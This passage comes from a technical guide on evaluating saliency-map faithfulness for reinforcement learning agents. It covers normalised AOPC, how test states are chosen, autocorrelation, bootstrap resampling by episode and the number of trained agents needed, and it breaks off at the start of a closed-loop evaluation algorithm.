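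In the benchmark's main results, the Q-value scores are fractions of the intact Q-value, while the advantage scores are still in units of reward, so the two can't be compared directly. Black Occlusion's scores in Pac-Man, 3.08 on the Q-value and 1.23 on the advantage, therefore don't show that its maps describe the Q-value better. Advantage scores from different games aren't comparable either, since a typical advantage may be much larger in one game than in another.

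The Q-value scores are also oddly large. A curve that jumped to the intact output at once and stayed there would have an area of 1, assuming the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. The best maps scored 3.08 in Pac-Man, 5.65 in Frostbite and 7.48 in Breakout, so partly uncovered screens must often have had Q-values several times higher than the full screen. These maps may uncover promising objects before threatening ones. A few states with a tiny $t$ may also pull the mean upwards. The Breakout score has a standard deviation of 9.6, which is consistent with a few very large values.

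Reporting the median would help to separate the two explanations. *One Wave To Explain Them All* reports the median over the test set for one of its faithfulness metrics because that metric can be unstable and produce outliers. For agents, though, a game may depend on a few decisions, and a map that is wrong in exactly those states could still have an excellent median. An experimenter could also report the share of states in which the real map beats a random one. This needs no normalisation, but it counts a narrow win as much as a large one.

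### Normalized AOPC

The options so far set the scale using the two ends of the curve. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) instead use the best and worst scores that any ranking of the features could achieve, in *Normalized AOPC*. They address the practice of comparing AOPC between models, which they found in eleven studies at leading machine learning venues.

They start with two linear models of four features, each equal to 1 in the example:

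$$f_1=0.2x_1+0.3x_2+0.1x_3+0.4x_4$$

$$f_2=0.1x_2+0.7x_3+0.2x_4$$

Both models output 1, and the correct importance of each feature is its weight. Removing the features of $f_1$ in the correct order gives cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1, which average 0.75. (Edin and colleagues divide by the number of removals and don't count the intact input.) For $f_2$ the drops are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, which average 0.9. Both explanations are perfect, but $f_2$ gets a higher AOPC because it relies mainly on one feature.

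Interactions between features matter too. Edin and colleagues add two models built from logical operations:

$$f_3=0.7(x_1\lor x_2)+0.3(x_3\lor x_4)$$

$$f_4=0.7(x_1\land x_2)+0.3(x_3\land x_4)$$

In $f_3$ either feature of a pair is enough, so removing one of them does nothing until the other is gone. In $f_4$ both are necessary, so removing one has the full effect at once. These are the lowest and highest AOPC that any order can reach:

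| Model | Lowest AOPC | Highest AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| $f_2$ | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| $f_3$ | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| $f_4$ | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible map for $f_4$ scores higher than the best possible map for $f_3$. An agent could behave like $f_3$ if it can read the same fact from two places on the screen, and every saliency method would then look poor on it.

Normalized AOPC (NAOPC) expresses a score as a position between the limits for that model $f$ and that input $x$. For a removal order $r$, the algorithm in the paper computes

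$$\mathrm{NAOPC}(f,x,r)=\frac{\mathrm{AOPC}(f,x,r)-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{low}}(f,x)}{\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{high}}(f,x)-\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{low}}(f,x)}$$

The best order scores 1 and the worst scores 0, so the perfect explanations of $f_1$ and $f_2$ now both score 1. A study that reports NAOPC still needs a random baseline, because a score of 0 doesn't mean chance. In the earlier example of the classifier that recognises a dog, the limits are 0.205 and 0.4375, so the map's AOPC of 0.425 becomes 0.95 and the random baseline becomes 0.57.

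The denominator of NAOPC can't be negative, so the score never inverts, and with exact limits it stays between 0 and 1. Multiplying all rewards by 10 multiplies the AOPC and both limits by 10, so the normalised Q-value score stays the same. But a state where nothing on the screen makes much difference gets as much weight in the average as one where the agent's life depends on one object.

Edin and colleagues tested the idea on twelve language models that classify text, with eight saliency methods and five datasets. On short restaurant and business reviews, the highest possible AOPC was around 0.3 for one model and around 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second.

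Normalisation often changed which model looked most faithful. Edin and colleagues compared the rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. For rankings of models, it ranged from 0.25 to 1, depending on the dataset and on whether they removed the most or least relevant words first. For rankings of saliency methods within a model, it ranged from 0.81 to 0.99. They conclude that normalisation is unnecessary for comparing methods on one model, but caution that they tested too few models and tasks to rule out exceptions. A correlation of 0.81 means that roughly one pair of methods in ten switched order. The order can change because the limits differ between inputs, so NAOPC reweights the inputs much as division by $t$ does.

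Edin and colleagues recommend normalising even when two models differ only in their random seed, which is relevant to comparisons between trained agents. The recommendation follows from their argument that small differences in a network can change the limits. Their twelve models differed in architecture or training data, so they did not test the recommendation for models that differ only in seed.

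NAOPC doesn't remove every difference between models. On long reviews, the best saliency method still scored 0.75 for one model and 0.44 for another after normalisation. Edin and colleagues suspect that the second model combines words in ways that the saliency methods don't allow for. If so, the gap is a real difference in how well the maps describe the two models, which a comparison should detect.

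The main obstacle is that finding the exact limits for $N$ features means trying all $N!$ orders. Edin and colleagues approximate the limits with a beam search, which builds the order one feature at a time and keeps only the best $B$ candidates at each step. This takes about $BN^2$ runs of the network. A beam size of 5 was enough for most of their datasets, but a set of news articles needed 1,000, perhaps because several words had to be removed together before the prediction changed.

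An Atari frame of 84 by 84 pixels has 7,056 features, so a beam of 5 would need about 250 million runs per state. Dividing the frame into 144 patches of 7 by 7 pixels reduces this to about 104,000 runs. That is feasible for a few dozen states and a small network, but would take a lot of compute for 1,000 states and several agents. The experimenter would also have to score the saliency maps on the same patches, which loses any detail inside them.

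### Where the states come from

An agent's test states usually come from its own play. This suits checking one agent's maps, because the result then describes situations the agent meets. All saliency methods should be tested on the same states, so that none benefits from easier ones.

Choosing states is harder when comparing two agents. If each agent is scored on the states it visits, a difference in scores may only mean that one agent reaches later and more complicated parts of the game. If both are scored on the same states, some may be unfamiliar to one agent, and its output in those states may mean little.

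In *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics*, Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf (2024) let an agent play ten episodes of a custom Pong game, kept the frames in which every object was visible and none overlapped, and sampled 150 of them. In the 2025 study that compared four algorithms on Atari, Beylier and colleagues switched to a fixed dataset for each environment. They collected three inputs from each of ten untrained and ten trained A2C agents and kept 50 of the 60.

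The switch to fixed inputs was meant to help follow agents throughout training, since any change in the results must then come from the network. Some agents also failed to produce usable states. In Space Invaders, for example, an agent that never shoots leaves no shots on the screen to measure.

Beylier and colleagues report results for both fixed and regenerated states only for Breakout. The overall development and final results were similar, and DQN and QR-DQN agents ended up relying on the bricks in both cases. For these two algorithms, however, the amount of relevance on the ball and the bricks differed between fixed and regenerated states at some points, around 1 million and 4 million training steps. The choice of states therefore seems to matter little for a broad conclusion about fully trained Breakout agents, but more for conclusions about a particular moment in training.

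The fixed dataset excludes states with overlapping objects, so it probably leaves out moments when the ball touches the paddle or a ghost catches Pac-Man, which are among the most important in these games. Half of the original 60 inputs came from untrained agents, so a strong agent may rarely encounter anything like them. The other half came from trained A2C agents, which could make those states less typical of DQN play.

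It would also be a mistake to treat this comparison as evidence about AOPC. Beylier and colleagues ran no deletion or insertion test. They added up the relevance that falls on each object $o$ and averaged it over the dataset $X$:

$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\,R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

$R_k(x)$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ in the last hidden layer, and $R_o^{(k)}(x)$ is the part of that relevance that goes back to object $o$. $S$ contains the neurons that account for 90 per cent of the relevance in that state. The calculation starts from the network's whole output rather than the chosen action, so for a DQN it can't separate the estimate of the situation from the choice of action.

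Scale is also a problem for LRP because the relevance scores in each state add up to the network's output, so their total is much larger in states with large Q-values. Beylier and colleagues report shares, such as 60 per cent for the bricks, which requires a rescaling step that the formula doesn't include. If they rescale after averaging, states with large Q-values count more in the result.

The closest they come to a faithfulness test is the experiment with recoloured bricks, which measured the relative change in reward:

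$$\Delta r=\frac{r_{\text{perturbed}}-r_{\text{unaltered}}}{r_{\text{unaltered}}}$$

All ten agents of each algorithm were evaluated after every million training steps, with the reward averaged over ten episodes. $\Delta r$ is normalised by the intact value, which has the usual weakness that a small change in reward produces a large $\Delta r$ early in training, when an agent scores only a point or two.

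Beylier and colleagues also tested how many states they needed. They sampled 3,072 combinations of the number of images, from 5 to 200, and the share of relevance to keep. The number of images affected the values, but the overall pattern was consistent even with few images, so they used 50. An insertion or deletion test may need more states, because it relies on a ranking of thousands of pixels, which is far more detailed than sums over four or five objects.

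### Whether ten states can stand in for a thousand

An experimenter can select a few informative states instead of using every state. Huber and colleagues needed a small set because some of their saliency methods took several seconds per map and they had thousands of settings to try. They tested 22 subsets of ten Pac-Man states. Ten subsets were random, and the other twelve came from variants of HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an algorithm that picks important but dissimilar states to summarise an agent's behaviour.

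The 28 Occlusion settings were ranked by insertion score on each subset, and each ranking was compared with the one from all 1,000 states. The best subset reached a Spearman rank correlation of 0.96 for the advantage and 0.95 for the Q-value. Its Kendall correlations were 0.85 and 0.81, so about 28 and 36 of the 378 pairs of settings were in a different order than in the full ranking.

These results are impressive for 1 per cent of the states, but they probably overstate how well a new subset would do. Huber and colleagues picked the best of 22 candidates using the same 1,000 states they compared it with, so its results are partly due to luck. They acknowledge that the evidence is not conclusive. All 28 settings also came from one saliency method on one game, and a subset that ranks patch sizes correctly might not rank Occlusion against LIME correctly.

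HIGHLIGHTS-DIV produced the best subset, but it worked well only when Huber and colleagues required the states to be so different from one another that the algorithm could barely find ten. With a looser requirement, it did worse than random selection. This suggests that many of the 1,000 states were near-duplicates.

A selected subset of states is suitable for ranking methods, but not for estimating an average over play. If the algorithm mostly selects states where the choice of action matters a lot, the scores will describe those states and not typical play.

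### Averaging by state or by episode

Episodes differ in length, so it matters whether each state or each episode gets equal weight. Suppose an agent plays two episodes. One lasts 900 states, in which the saliency maps score 0.2 on average, and the other lasts 100 states, in which they score 0.8. The average over states is

$$\frac{900\times0.2+100\times0.8}{1000}=0.26$$

and the average over episodes is

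$$\frac{0.2+0.8}{2}=0.5$$

The state-weighted mean is the expected score at a randomly chosen moment of play, so it suits a user who plans to view saliency maps while the agent runs. The episode-weighted mean is the expected score for a randomly chosen game, which suits a user who wants to understand why games end as they do.

The two means differ only if longer episodes tend to have higher or lower scores than short ones. This is quite likely, because length often reflects how well the agent is playing. A long game of Breakout usually means that the agent kept returning the ball, so a state-weighted mean mostly describes successful play. In a maze where the episode ends at the exit, a long episode means that the agent got lost, so a state-weighted mean would mostly describe failure. When the means are far apart, a study should report both and examine how the score changes with episode length.

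A fixed number of consecutive states makes this harder to control. Huber and colleagues describe their 1,000 states as a stream of gameplay but don't report how many episodes it contains. The stream may cover several short games for a weak agent and only part of one game for a strong agent.

### How much information a stream of states holds

Because neighbouring states are nearly identical, their scores tend to be alike as well. This autocorrelation doesn't bias the mean, but it does increase its variance. If the scores have standard deviation $\sigma$, and scores $k$ steps apart have correlation $\rho_k$, the variance of the mean of $n$ scores is

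$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k\right]$$

For independent scores the bracket equals 1. In the simplest model of a correlated series, called first-order autocorrelation, the correlation shrinks by the same factor $\varphi$ with each step, so $\rho_k=\varphi^k$. For a long series the bracket is then close to $(1+\varphi)/(1-\varphi)$, and the number of independent scores that would give an equally certain mean is

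$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx n\,\frac{1-\varphi}{1+\varphi}$$

With $\varphi=0.95$ and 1,000 states, this gives $1000\times0.05/1.95$, or about 26, so the true standard error is about six times what the usual formula gives.

An error of this size could change how we read some of the Atari results. In Frostbite, grey Occlusion scored 0.66 on the advantage with noise insertion, against 0.40 for random maps, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.2. The difference of 0.26 would be about five standard errors if the 1,000 states were independent, but less than one if they were equivalent to 26 independent states.

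This calculation treats the two sets of scores as unrelated, which is too pessimistic if both maps do well or badly in the same states. The experimenter should instead subtract one score from the other in each state and analyse the differences. The value of 0.95 is only an illustration, because Huber and colleagues don't report the autocorrelation of their scores. It is easy to measure from the scores, and could be much lower than the similarity of the frames suggests, for example if the chosen action keeps changing.

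When scores are strongly autocorrelated, the experimenter can evaluate far fewer states and lose almost no information. With $\varphi=0.95$, the scores of states 20 steps apart have a correlation of only 0.36. Taking every 20th state leaves 50 of the original 1,000, and these carry about as much information as 24 independent ones, for a twentieth of the work. It would be better to use the time saved to evaluate more episodes than to evaluate more states from the same ones.

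### Resampling by episode

The formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ depends on a simple model of the correlation, and real games are less regular. Resampling whole episodes avoids the need for such a model. To compare two saliency maps, the experimenter takes these steps:

1. Record several complete episodes and compute the difference between the two maps' scores in each state.
2. Draw episodes at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original set. Some episodes will appear more than once and others not at all.
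3. Compute the mean difference for this new set, weighting by state or by episode as in the main analysis.
4. Repeat the draw several thousand times.
5. Report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the resulting means.

The resampled sets keep the correlation between neighbouring states because each episode's states stay together. Resampling states individually would lose that correlation and make the confidence interval far too narrow.

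The method needs more than a few episodes. With the two episodes in the example above, a draw contains the long one twice, the short one twice, or one of each, so the state-weighted mean can only be 0.2, 0.8 or 0.26. Three possible values are too few for a meaningful interval. Even with five or six episodes the interval tends to be too narrow, so a few dozen would be a sensible target.

The episodes also have to differ from one another. If the game and the agent are both deterministic, every episode from the same starting point is identical, so a hundred episodes provide no more information than one. Beylier and colleagues randomised the ball's initial direction in their custom Pong so that agents could not memorise a sequence of actions. In an evaluation, random starts also keep the test episodes from repeating.

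Some continuous-control tasks have no natural end. For these, the experimenter can cut the recording into blocks and resample the blocks, provided each is much longer than the time over which scores stay correlated. With $\varphi=0.95$, the correlation falls below 0.01 after about 90 steps, so blocks of several hundred states would be long enough.

An interval from either kind of resampling applies only to the agent that produced the episodes, not to other agents trained with the same algorithm.

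## How many trained agents to evaluate

The number of agents a study needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. A company that wants to know whether a saliency method is faithful for the one controller it has deployed should test that controller over many episodes, and training others would not help. A researcher who recommends a method for DQN agents in general is making a claim about networks that other people will train later, so testing only one DQN gives that claim weak support.

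*Let's Play Again* (2019), a study of Atari agents, uses the term "seeded model" for a network trained with one choice of settings and one random seed. It examines how much a single seeded model varies, which is what the owner of a deployed agent needs to know. Variation between training runs matters to the owner only after retraining, because the retrained network is a new agent that the old test doesn't cover.

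### Why more states can't replace more agents

An agent processes every state with the same weights. Suppose an agent happened to learn early in training to use the score display as a guide to its situation, and a saliency method is unusually good at showing this reliance. The method will then score well in nearly every state the agent visits. Evaluating more states makes the score for this agent more precise, but gives no information about agents that never learned to rely on the display.

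Suppose a study scores $A$ agents on $E$ episodes each, with $S$ states per episode. Let $\sigma_A$ be the standard deviation of the agents' true mean scores, $\sigma_E$ that of the episode means within an agent, and $\sigma_S$ that of the states within an episode. The variance of the overall mean is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\frac{\sigma_A^2}{A}+\frac{\sigma_E^2}{AE}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{AES}$$

The number of agents divides all three terms, but the number of states divides only the last one. (If scores within an episode are autocorrelated, $S$ should be the effective number of states.)

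The table assumes standard deviations of 0.3 for agents, 0.4 for episodes and 1.0 for states. The first four designs use 1,000 states in all.

| Agents | Episodes per agent | States per episode | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 4 | 50 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 2 | 50 | 0.13 |
| 20 | 1 | 50 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 50 | 0.30 |

Spreading 1,000 states over ten agents instead of one cuts the standard error from 0.31 to 0.13, whereas evaluating a single agent on 100,000 states leaves it close to 0.31.

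For a claim about that one agent, the first term disappears because the agent is no longer treated as a sample. The standard error with 1,000 states is then about 0.095, which is also what a single-agent study would report if it analysed its episodes correctly. The error for a general claim is three times as large, but the study's data would not show this because estimating $\sigma_A$ requires more than one agent.

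### Using a pilot study to choose the number

To estimate $\sigma_A$, the experimenter can train a few agents, score the saliency method on each, and compute the standard deviation of the agents' mean scores. If the agent term dominates the variance, a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus $h$ requires about

$$A\approx\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma_A}{h}\right)^2$$

agents. With $\sigma_A=0.3$ and $h=0.1$ this gives 34.6, or 35 agents. An interval half as wide would need four times as many.

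The agent term dominates only if each agent plays enough episodes. Under the same assumptions, the experimenter needs 39 agents if each plays 20 episodes, but 70 if each plays only two. The standard deviation from a pilot already includes the extra noise from estimating each agent's mean over a limited number of episodes. The experimenter can use it directly in the formula if the main study will have the same number of episodes and states per agent.

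A small pilot gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) found that an estimate from five runs is about 6 per cent too low on average and can easily be 40 per cent too low. In the paper's example, a 40 per cent underestimate leads the experimenter to choose 7 runs per algorithm when 17 are needed. In the saliency example, the same error would lead the experimenter to train 13 agents instead of 35.

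The estimate can also be too high. If agents' scores are roughly normal and the scores of five pilot agents have a standard deviation of 0.3, the 95 per cent interval for the true standard deviation runs from 0.18 to 0.86. The number of agents required could then be from 13 to 286. With 20 pilot agents and the same standard deviation, the range narrows to 20 to 74.

Colas and colleagues advise using at least 20 runs in the pilot and more than the calculated number in the main study. Researchers may be unable to train even 20 agents for an entire saliency study. They can instead count the pilot agents as the first part of the main study and keep adding agents until the interval is narrow enough. They should decide whether to continue based on the width of the interval, never on which method is ahead. They should also set a minimum number of agents in advance, because a few agents may happen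 to be similar and produce a narrow interval.

### Scoring every method on the same agents

Comparing two methods usually takes more data than measuring one. If each method had its own set of agents, the number per method for a difference $\Delta$ would be

$$N\approx\frac{2\sigma^2(1.96+0.84)^2}{\Delta^2}\approx\frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

If saliency scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two methods takes 142 agents per method, assuming a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning as a later stage of model training, applies the same kind of calculation to training runs. When results have a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 runs per configuration, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about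 99.

Saliency studies can avoid most of this cost. Two learning algorithms can't share a trained agent, but two saliency methods can explain the same agent in the same states. The experimenter then analyses the difference within each agent, and any quirk that raises or lowers both scores drops out. These invented scores show the effect:

| Agent | Method 1 | Method 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
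| 1 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The two columns come from the same agents, so the standard error of the difference is 0.022. With different agents in each column, it would be 0.18, too large to distinguish the difference from noise. Real scores will rarely be so strongly correlated. If each method has a standard deviation of 0.3 and their scores have a correlation of 0.8 across agents, detecting a difference of 0.1 takes about 29 agents, each scored with both methods.

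Pairing helps less when the difference between the methods' scores varies from agent to agent. For example, one method might do well on agents that attend to the ball and another on agents that attend to the bricks. This variation is what matters for a comparison, and only evaluating more agents can average it out.

A sign test is the simplest way to analyse paired results. It counts how many agents favour each method and ignores the size of the differences. If the methods were equally good, five agents would all favour the same one with probability

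$$2\times\left(\tfrac12\right)^5=0.0625$$

so five agents can't reach the usual 5 per cent level even when they all agree. Six can, with a p-value of 0.031. If one agent dissents, the study needs nine, because eight out of nine gives 0.039.

A paired t-test on the five differences in the table gives a p-value of about 0.011, because it also uses the fact that the differences are similar in size. However, unlike the sign test, it assumes that the differences are roughly normal, and five numbers are too few to check that.

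Comparing more methods requires more agents. Seven saliency methods make 21 pairs, so at the 5 per cent level about one pair would appear to differ by chance even if all seven were equally good. The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend considering, divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 21 comparisons, the sign test then requires at least ten agents, and with only ten, all of them must favour the same method in a pair.

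### Resampling agents before episodes

Resampling by episode extends to several agents with one extra step. In each round, the experimenter draws agents at random, with replacement, before drawing episodes from each of those agents. The experimenter then averages the differences between the two methods within each agent, and averages those results over the agents. The rest of the procedure is the same as for a single agent.

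A common mistake is to pool all the episodes and resample from the pool. With ten agents and 20 episodes each, this treats the data as 200 independent episodes. Under the standard deviations assumed above, it gives a standard error of 0.037 when the true value is about 0.1.

Drawing episodes as well as agents makes the interval slightly too wide, because each agent's mean already includes the noise from its episodes. The effect is small when each agent has many episodes.

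Having too few agents is a more serious problem. Colas and colleagues repeatedly split 42 runs of one algorithm into two groups to estimate how often statistical tests give false positives. With five runs per group, a bootstrap test with an intended false positive rate of 5 per cent had a rate of about 10 per cent. They advise against the bootstrap for fewer than 20 runs and prefer Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. For saliency methods scored on the same agents, the equivalent is a paired t-test on each agent's mean scores.

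### What reinforcement learning research has found about seeds

Researchers who compare learning algorithms by reward met this problem earlier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) trained ten agents on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, using the policy-gradient algorithm TRPO and changing only the random seed. Splitting the runs into two groups of five produced learning curves that looked like they came from different algorithms, with an average t-statistic of −9.09 and a p-value of 0.0016.

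There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and Henderson and colleagues report one. Their result therefore shows that five runs can be badly misleading, but not how often.

Colas and colleagues compared two groups of five runs of the same continuous-control algorithm, DDPG, and found a difference with a p-value of 0.031. Their repeated splits of runs into groups suggest that such false positives are only slightly more frequent than the nominal 5 per cent with Welch's test. The larger problem with using five runs is missing real differences. When they compared two variants of DDPG, five runs per variant left a 51 per cent chance of missing a difference as large as the one they had observed. Ten runs per variant reduced this to 19 per cent.

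Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, worked on a much larger scale, running five algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that limits training to two to three hours of play per game. They then drew small samples from those runs to see what a typical paper would have reported. Published results on this benchmark mostly came from three or five runs and were usually summarized by the median score over games. Estimating this median accurately took 50 to 100 runs. One published ranking of two algorithms may have been the wrong way round.

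Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For eight scores of 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.1, the ordinary mean is 1.25 and the interquartile mean is 0.8. Like the median, it resists outliers, but it uses half the data instead of the middle one or two values, so it needs fewer runs. It would suit saliency scores distorted by a few extreme values. It would also hide a method's complete failure on one agent in five, so a study should publish the individual agents' scores next to it.

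They also recommend bootstrap intervals for as few as three to ten runs per game, rather than the advised minimum of 20, because they combine scores from many games. Three runs on each of 26 games provide 78 scores, compared with only three from a single game. Even so, their intervals were too narrow with three runs per game. A saliency study of a few agents on one game is much closer to the situation that Colas and colleagues warn about.

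In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) still describes reinforcement learning algorithms as sensitive to their settings and initialization, and warns that they can converge to poor policies without any visible sign.

All of this evidence concerns reward, which may not indicate how much faithfulness scores vary. Two agents can earn the same reward while relying on different parts of the screen, or differ in reward and still be equally easy to explain. No published study seems to report how much insertion or deletion scores vary between agents that differ only in their seed, so the value $\sigma_A = 0.3$ used in this section is only an illustration.

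### Variation between runs in a measure of faithfulness

The closest evidence comes from *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026), which studied a language model that follows a group conversation and decides whether to speak or stay silent. The model writes out its reasoning before deciding. Mendi and Bent trained it further by reinforcement learning with two rewards. One was given only for correct decisions, and the other added a bonus when the decision depended on the written reasoning. They did three training runs with each reward, using different seeds.

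To measure faithfulness, Mendi and Bent compared the model's decision after its full reasoning with its decision in two altered conditions. In one, they cut the reasoning off halfway. In the other, they replaced it with neutral text of the same length. Before the extra training, the decision changed in 27.7 per cent of cases with half the reasoning and 40.3 per cent with neutral text. The difference, 0.126, estimates how much the content of the first half influenced the decision. These are the results after training:

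| Reward | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| With bonus for dependence | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

The means differ by 0.056, but the three runs with the first reward span 0.18. A researcher with one run per reward could have found that adding the bonus led to anything from a loss of 0.047 to a gain of 0.180.

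The tests within each run show why using many examples doesn't solve the problem. For the reward without the bonus, the effect was negative in run 2 (p = 0.0015) and positive in run 3 (p < 0.000001). Each result is convincing for the network tested, but neither generalizes to the other. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run, not the individual example, is the right unit for comparing rewards.

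Their measure alters text that the model wrote itself, whereas a saliency metric alters the input. It also has no ranking of features to check, so it measures how much the model uses its reasoning, while AOPC measures how well a map matches a model. The runs also started from the same pretrained network, whereas most Atari agents start from random weights. The study is good evidence that a perturbation-based measure can vary a lot between runs, but we can't take a value of $\sigma_A$ for saliency maps from it.

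### How many agents saliency studies have used

The table covers the main Atari benchmark, the 2025 study by Beylier and colleagues, and Kim and Park's robot study, which used a policy learned from demonstrations.

| Study | What it measured | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues, Atari | Insertion scores and sanity checks | 1 per game, 4 games |
| Kim and Park, robot arm | Loss of task success after replacing inputs | 1 policy, 30 tasks |
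| Beylier and colleagues, Atari | Share of relevance on each object | 10 per algorithm and game |
| Beylier and colleagues, custom Pong | Share of relevance on each object | 50 per version of the game |
| Beylier and colleagues, simulated arm | Share of relevance on vision and body sensors | 3 or 10 per task (the paper gives both) |

The rows with many agents have no insertion or deletion scores. The only row with insertion scores, the Atari benchmark, has one agent per game, so it is good evidence about four particular networks.

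Its evidence is slightly stronger where its four agents agree. With black replacement, for example, Occlusion beats SARFA on the Q-value and loses to it on the advantage for all four agents. A sign test over four agents gives a p-value of 0.125, so chance alone could produce such agreement fairly often. But the two methods' formulas also predict this pattern, so it is reasonable to expect the same result from new DQNs. Finer rankings, such as which LIME variant does best in one game, have no comparable support.

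### Checkpoints, algorithms, architectures and games

Copies of a network saved during the same training run, called checkpoints, count as one agent in the variance formula because each inherits its weights and behavior from the one before. They can still show how faithfulness develops during that run.

The choice of checkpoint also affects the result. In the custom Pong study by Beylier and colleagues, agents relied first on the displayed scores, then on the ball, then on the opponent's paddle, and only late in training on their own paddle. A saliency method could do better at one of these stages than at another. Agarwal and colleagues found a related problem in how papers report reward. Some papers reported the best score during training, and others reported the score at the end. On Atari 100k, this choice mattered more than the difference between the algorithms.

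A saliency study should therefore choose its checkpoint in advance, normally the end of training. It should also keep the agents that trained badly or, before computing any saliency scores, state a rule for excluding them. *Let's Play Again* warns that selecting seeds can bias results, because trying many seeds and reporting only a few is a hidden form of multiple comparison.

Beylier and colleagues compared 40 agents for each of four Atari games and found that agents trained with the same algorithm had much more similar relevance profiles than agents trained with different ones. Separation between the algorithms ranged from 0.80 to 0.93 across the games, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Averaging faithfulness over ten DQN agents and ten PPO agents could hide that a saliency method works for only one group. A study that covers both algorithms should report their results separately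 and include enough agents for each.

Architecture and code can matter as much as the choice of algorithm. Henderson and colleagues trained PPO agents on HalfCheetah with two sizes of policy network. The average return was 2,201 with two hidden layers of 64 units, and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Three published implementations of TRPO, all with the smaller network, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on the same task. Each figure comes from only five runs, but most of these gaps are far larger than the reported errors. These are again differences in reward, but agents that behave so differently are unlikely to use their inputs in the same way. Papers should therefore report when their results come from only one codebase and one network size.

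Researchers rarely choose games at random. Huber and colleagues picked two games that DQN plays well and two that it plays badly. This choice suits a test of whether skill matters, but the four games don't support an error bar for Atari as a whole. Henderson and colleagues found that DDPG scored about four times as high as TRPO on HalfCheetah but about half as high on Walker2d, a simulated walker. If the ranking of saliency methods also changes between games, the average over a handful of games depends mostly on which ones the study included.

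An experimenter who can train ten agents could train all ten on one game or one on each of ten games. The first design measures the variation between seeds and supports a claim about that game. The second supports a broader claim if one method scores best on almost every game. If the results are mixed, though, the experimenter can't tell whether the differences come from the game or the seed. Training two or three agents per game would roughly separate the two effects.

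### The cost of training more agents

Training 35 agents for one game would take about 140 days on a single graphics processor. This estimate assumes roughly four days per agent, based on Agarwal and colleagues' figure of over 1,000 days for five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games under the standard protocol. Newer hardware is faster, but training time remains a serious obstacle for a small group.

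The experimenter can at least divide the budget well. Let $c_A$ be the cost of training one agent and $c_E$ the cost of evaluating one episode. For a fixed budget, the number of episodes per agent that minimises the variance is

$$E=\sqrt{\frac{c_A}{c_E}\cdot\frac{\sigma_E^2+\sigma_S^2/S}{\sigma_A^2}}$$

With the standard deviations assumed earlier and 50 states per episode, the best number of episodes per agent is $\sqrt{2c_A/c_E}$. If training an agent takes as much compute as evaluating 1,000 episodes, each agent should play about 45 episodes. If trained agents are already freely available, it is better to use all of them and evaluate fewer episodes with each.

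Evaluation can also take a lot of compute. With 3,000 masks per RISE map and an insertion curve of 85 points, evaluating one saliency method on 50 states takes about 154,000 runs of the network. In that case, using fewer states per episode would free time for more agents.

Smaller environments also reduce the compute needed to train each agent. Beylier and colleagues trained 50 agents per version of their custom Pong, and Mendi and Bent's training runs took only two to three hours each. A simple game can show whether a method's faithfulness varies between seeds at all, which nobody yet seems to know for insertion and deletion scores. The variance measured there may not carry over to Atari, but it would be a better starting point for planning than a guess.

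A group that can evaluate only one agent can still publish a useful result if it claims only that the method was faithful for that agent. If it also releases the trained network and the score for every state, other groups can add agents and estimate the variance between them, which a single-agent study cannot measure.

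## Measuring the loss of reward when the agent acts on masked observations

Most of the tests described so far mask part of a recorded state and read the network's output, but the agent never acts on the masked screen. Huber and colleagues, for instance, took their 1,000 states per game from ordinary play, and the insertion and deletion algorithms in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* query the policy at every step without advancing the game. Such tests show whether the highlighted pixels affect a decision, but not whether the agent would play worse without them.

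A closed-loop test measures the loss of reward directly. The agent acts on masked observations for a whole episode, and the experimenter records the return. Papers don't always make clear whether they ran this test. For example, *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning* describes a deletion test of a DQN on Breakout that measures how quickly performance falls, but "performance" could mean the network's output or the game score.

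### The closed-loop algorithm

1. Start an episode with a fixed random seed.
2. At each time step, compute the saliency map for the current unmasked observation and the action the agent would choose on it.
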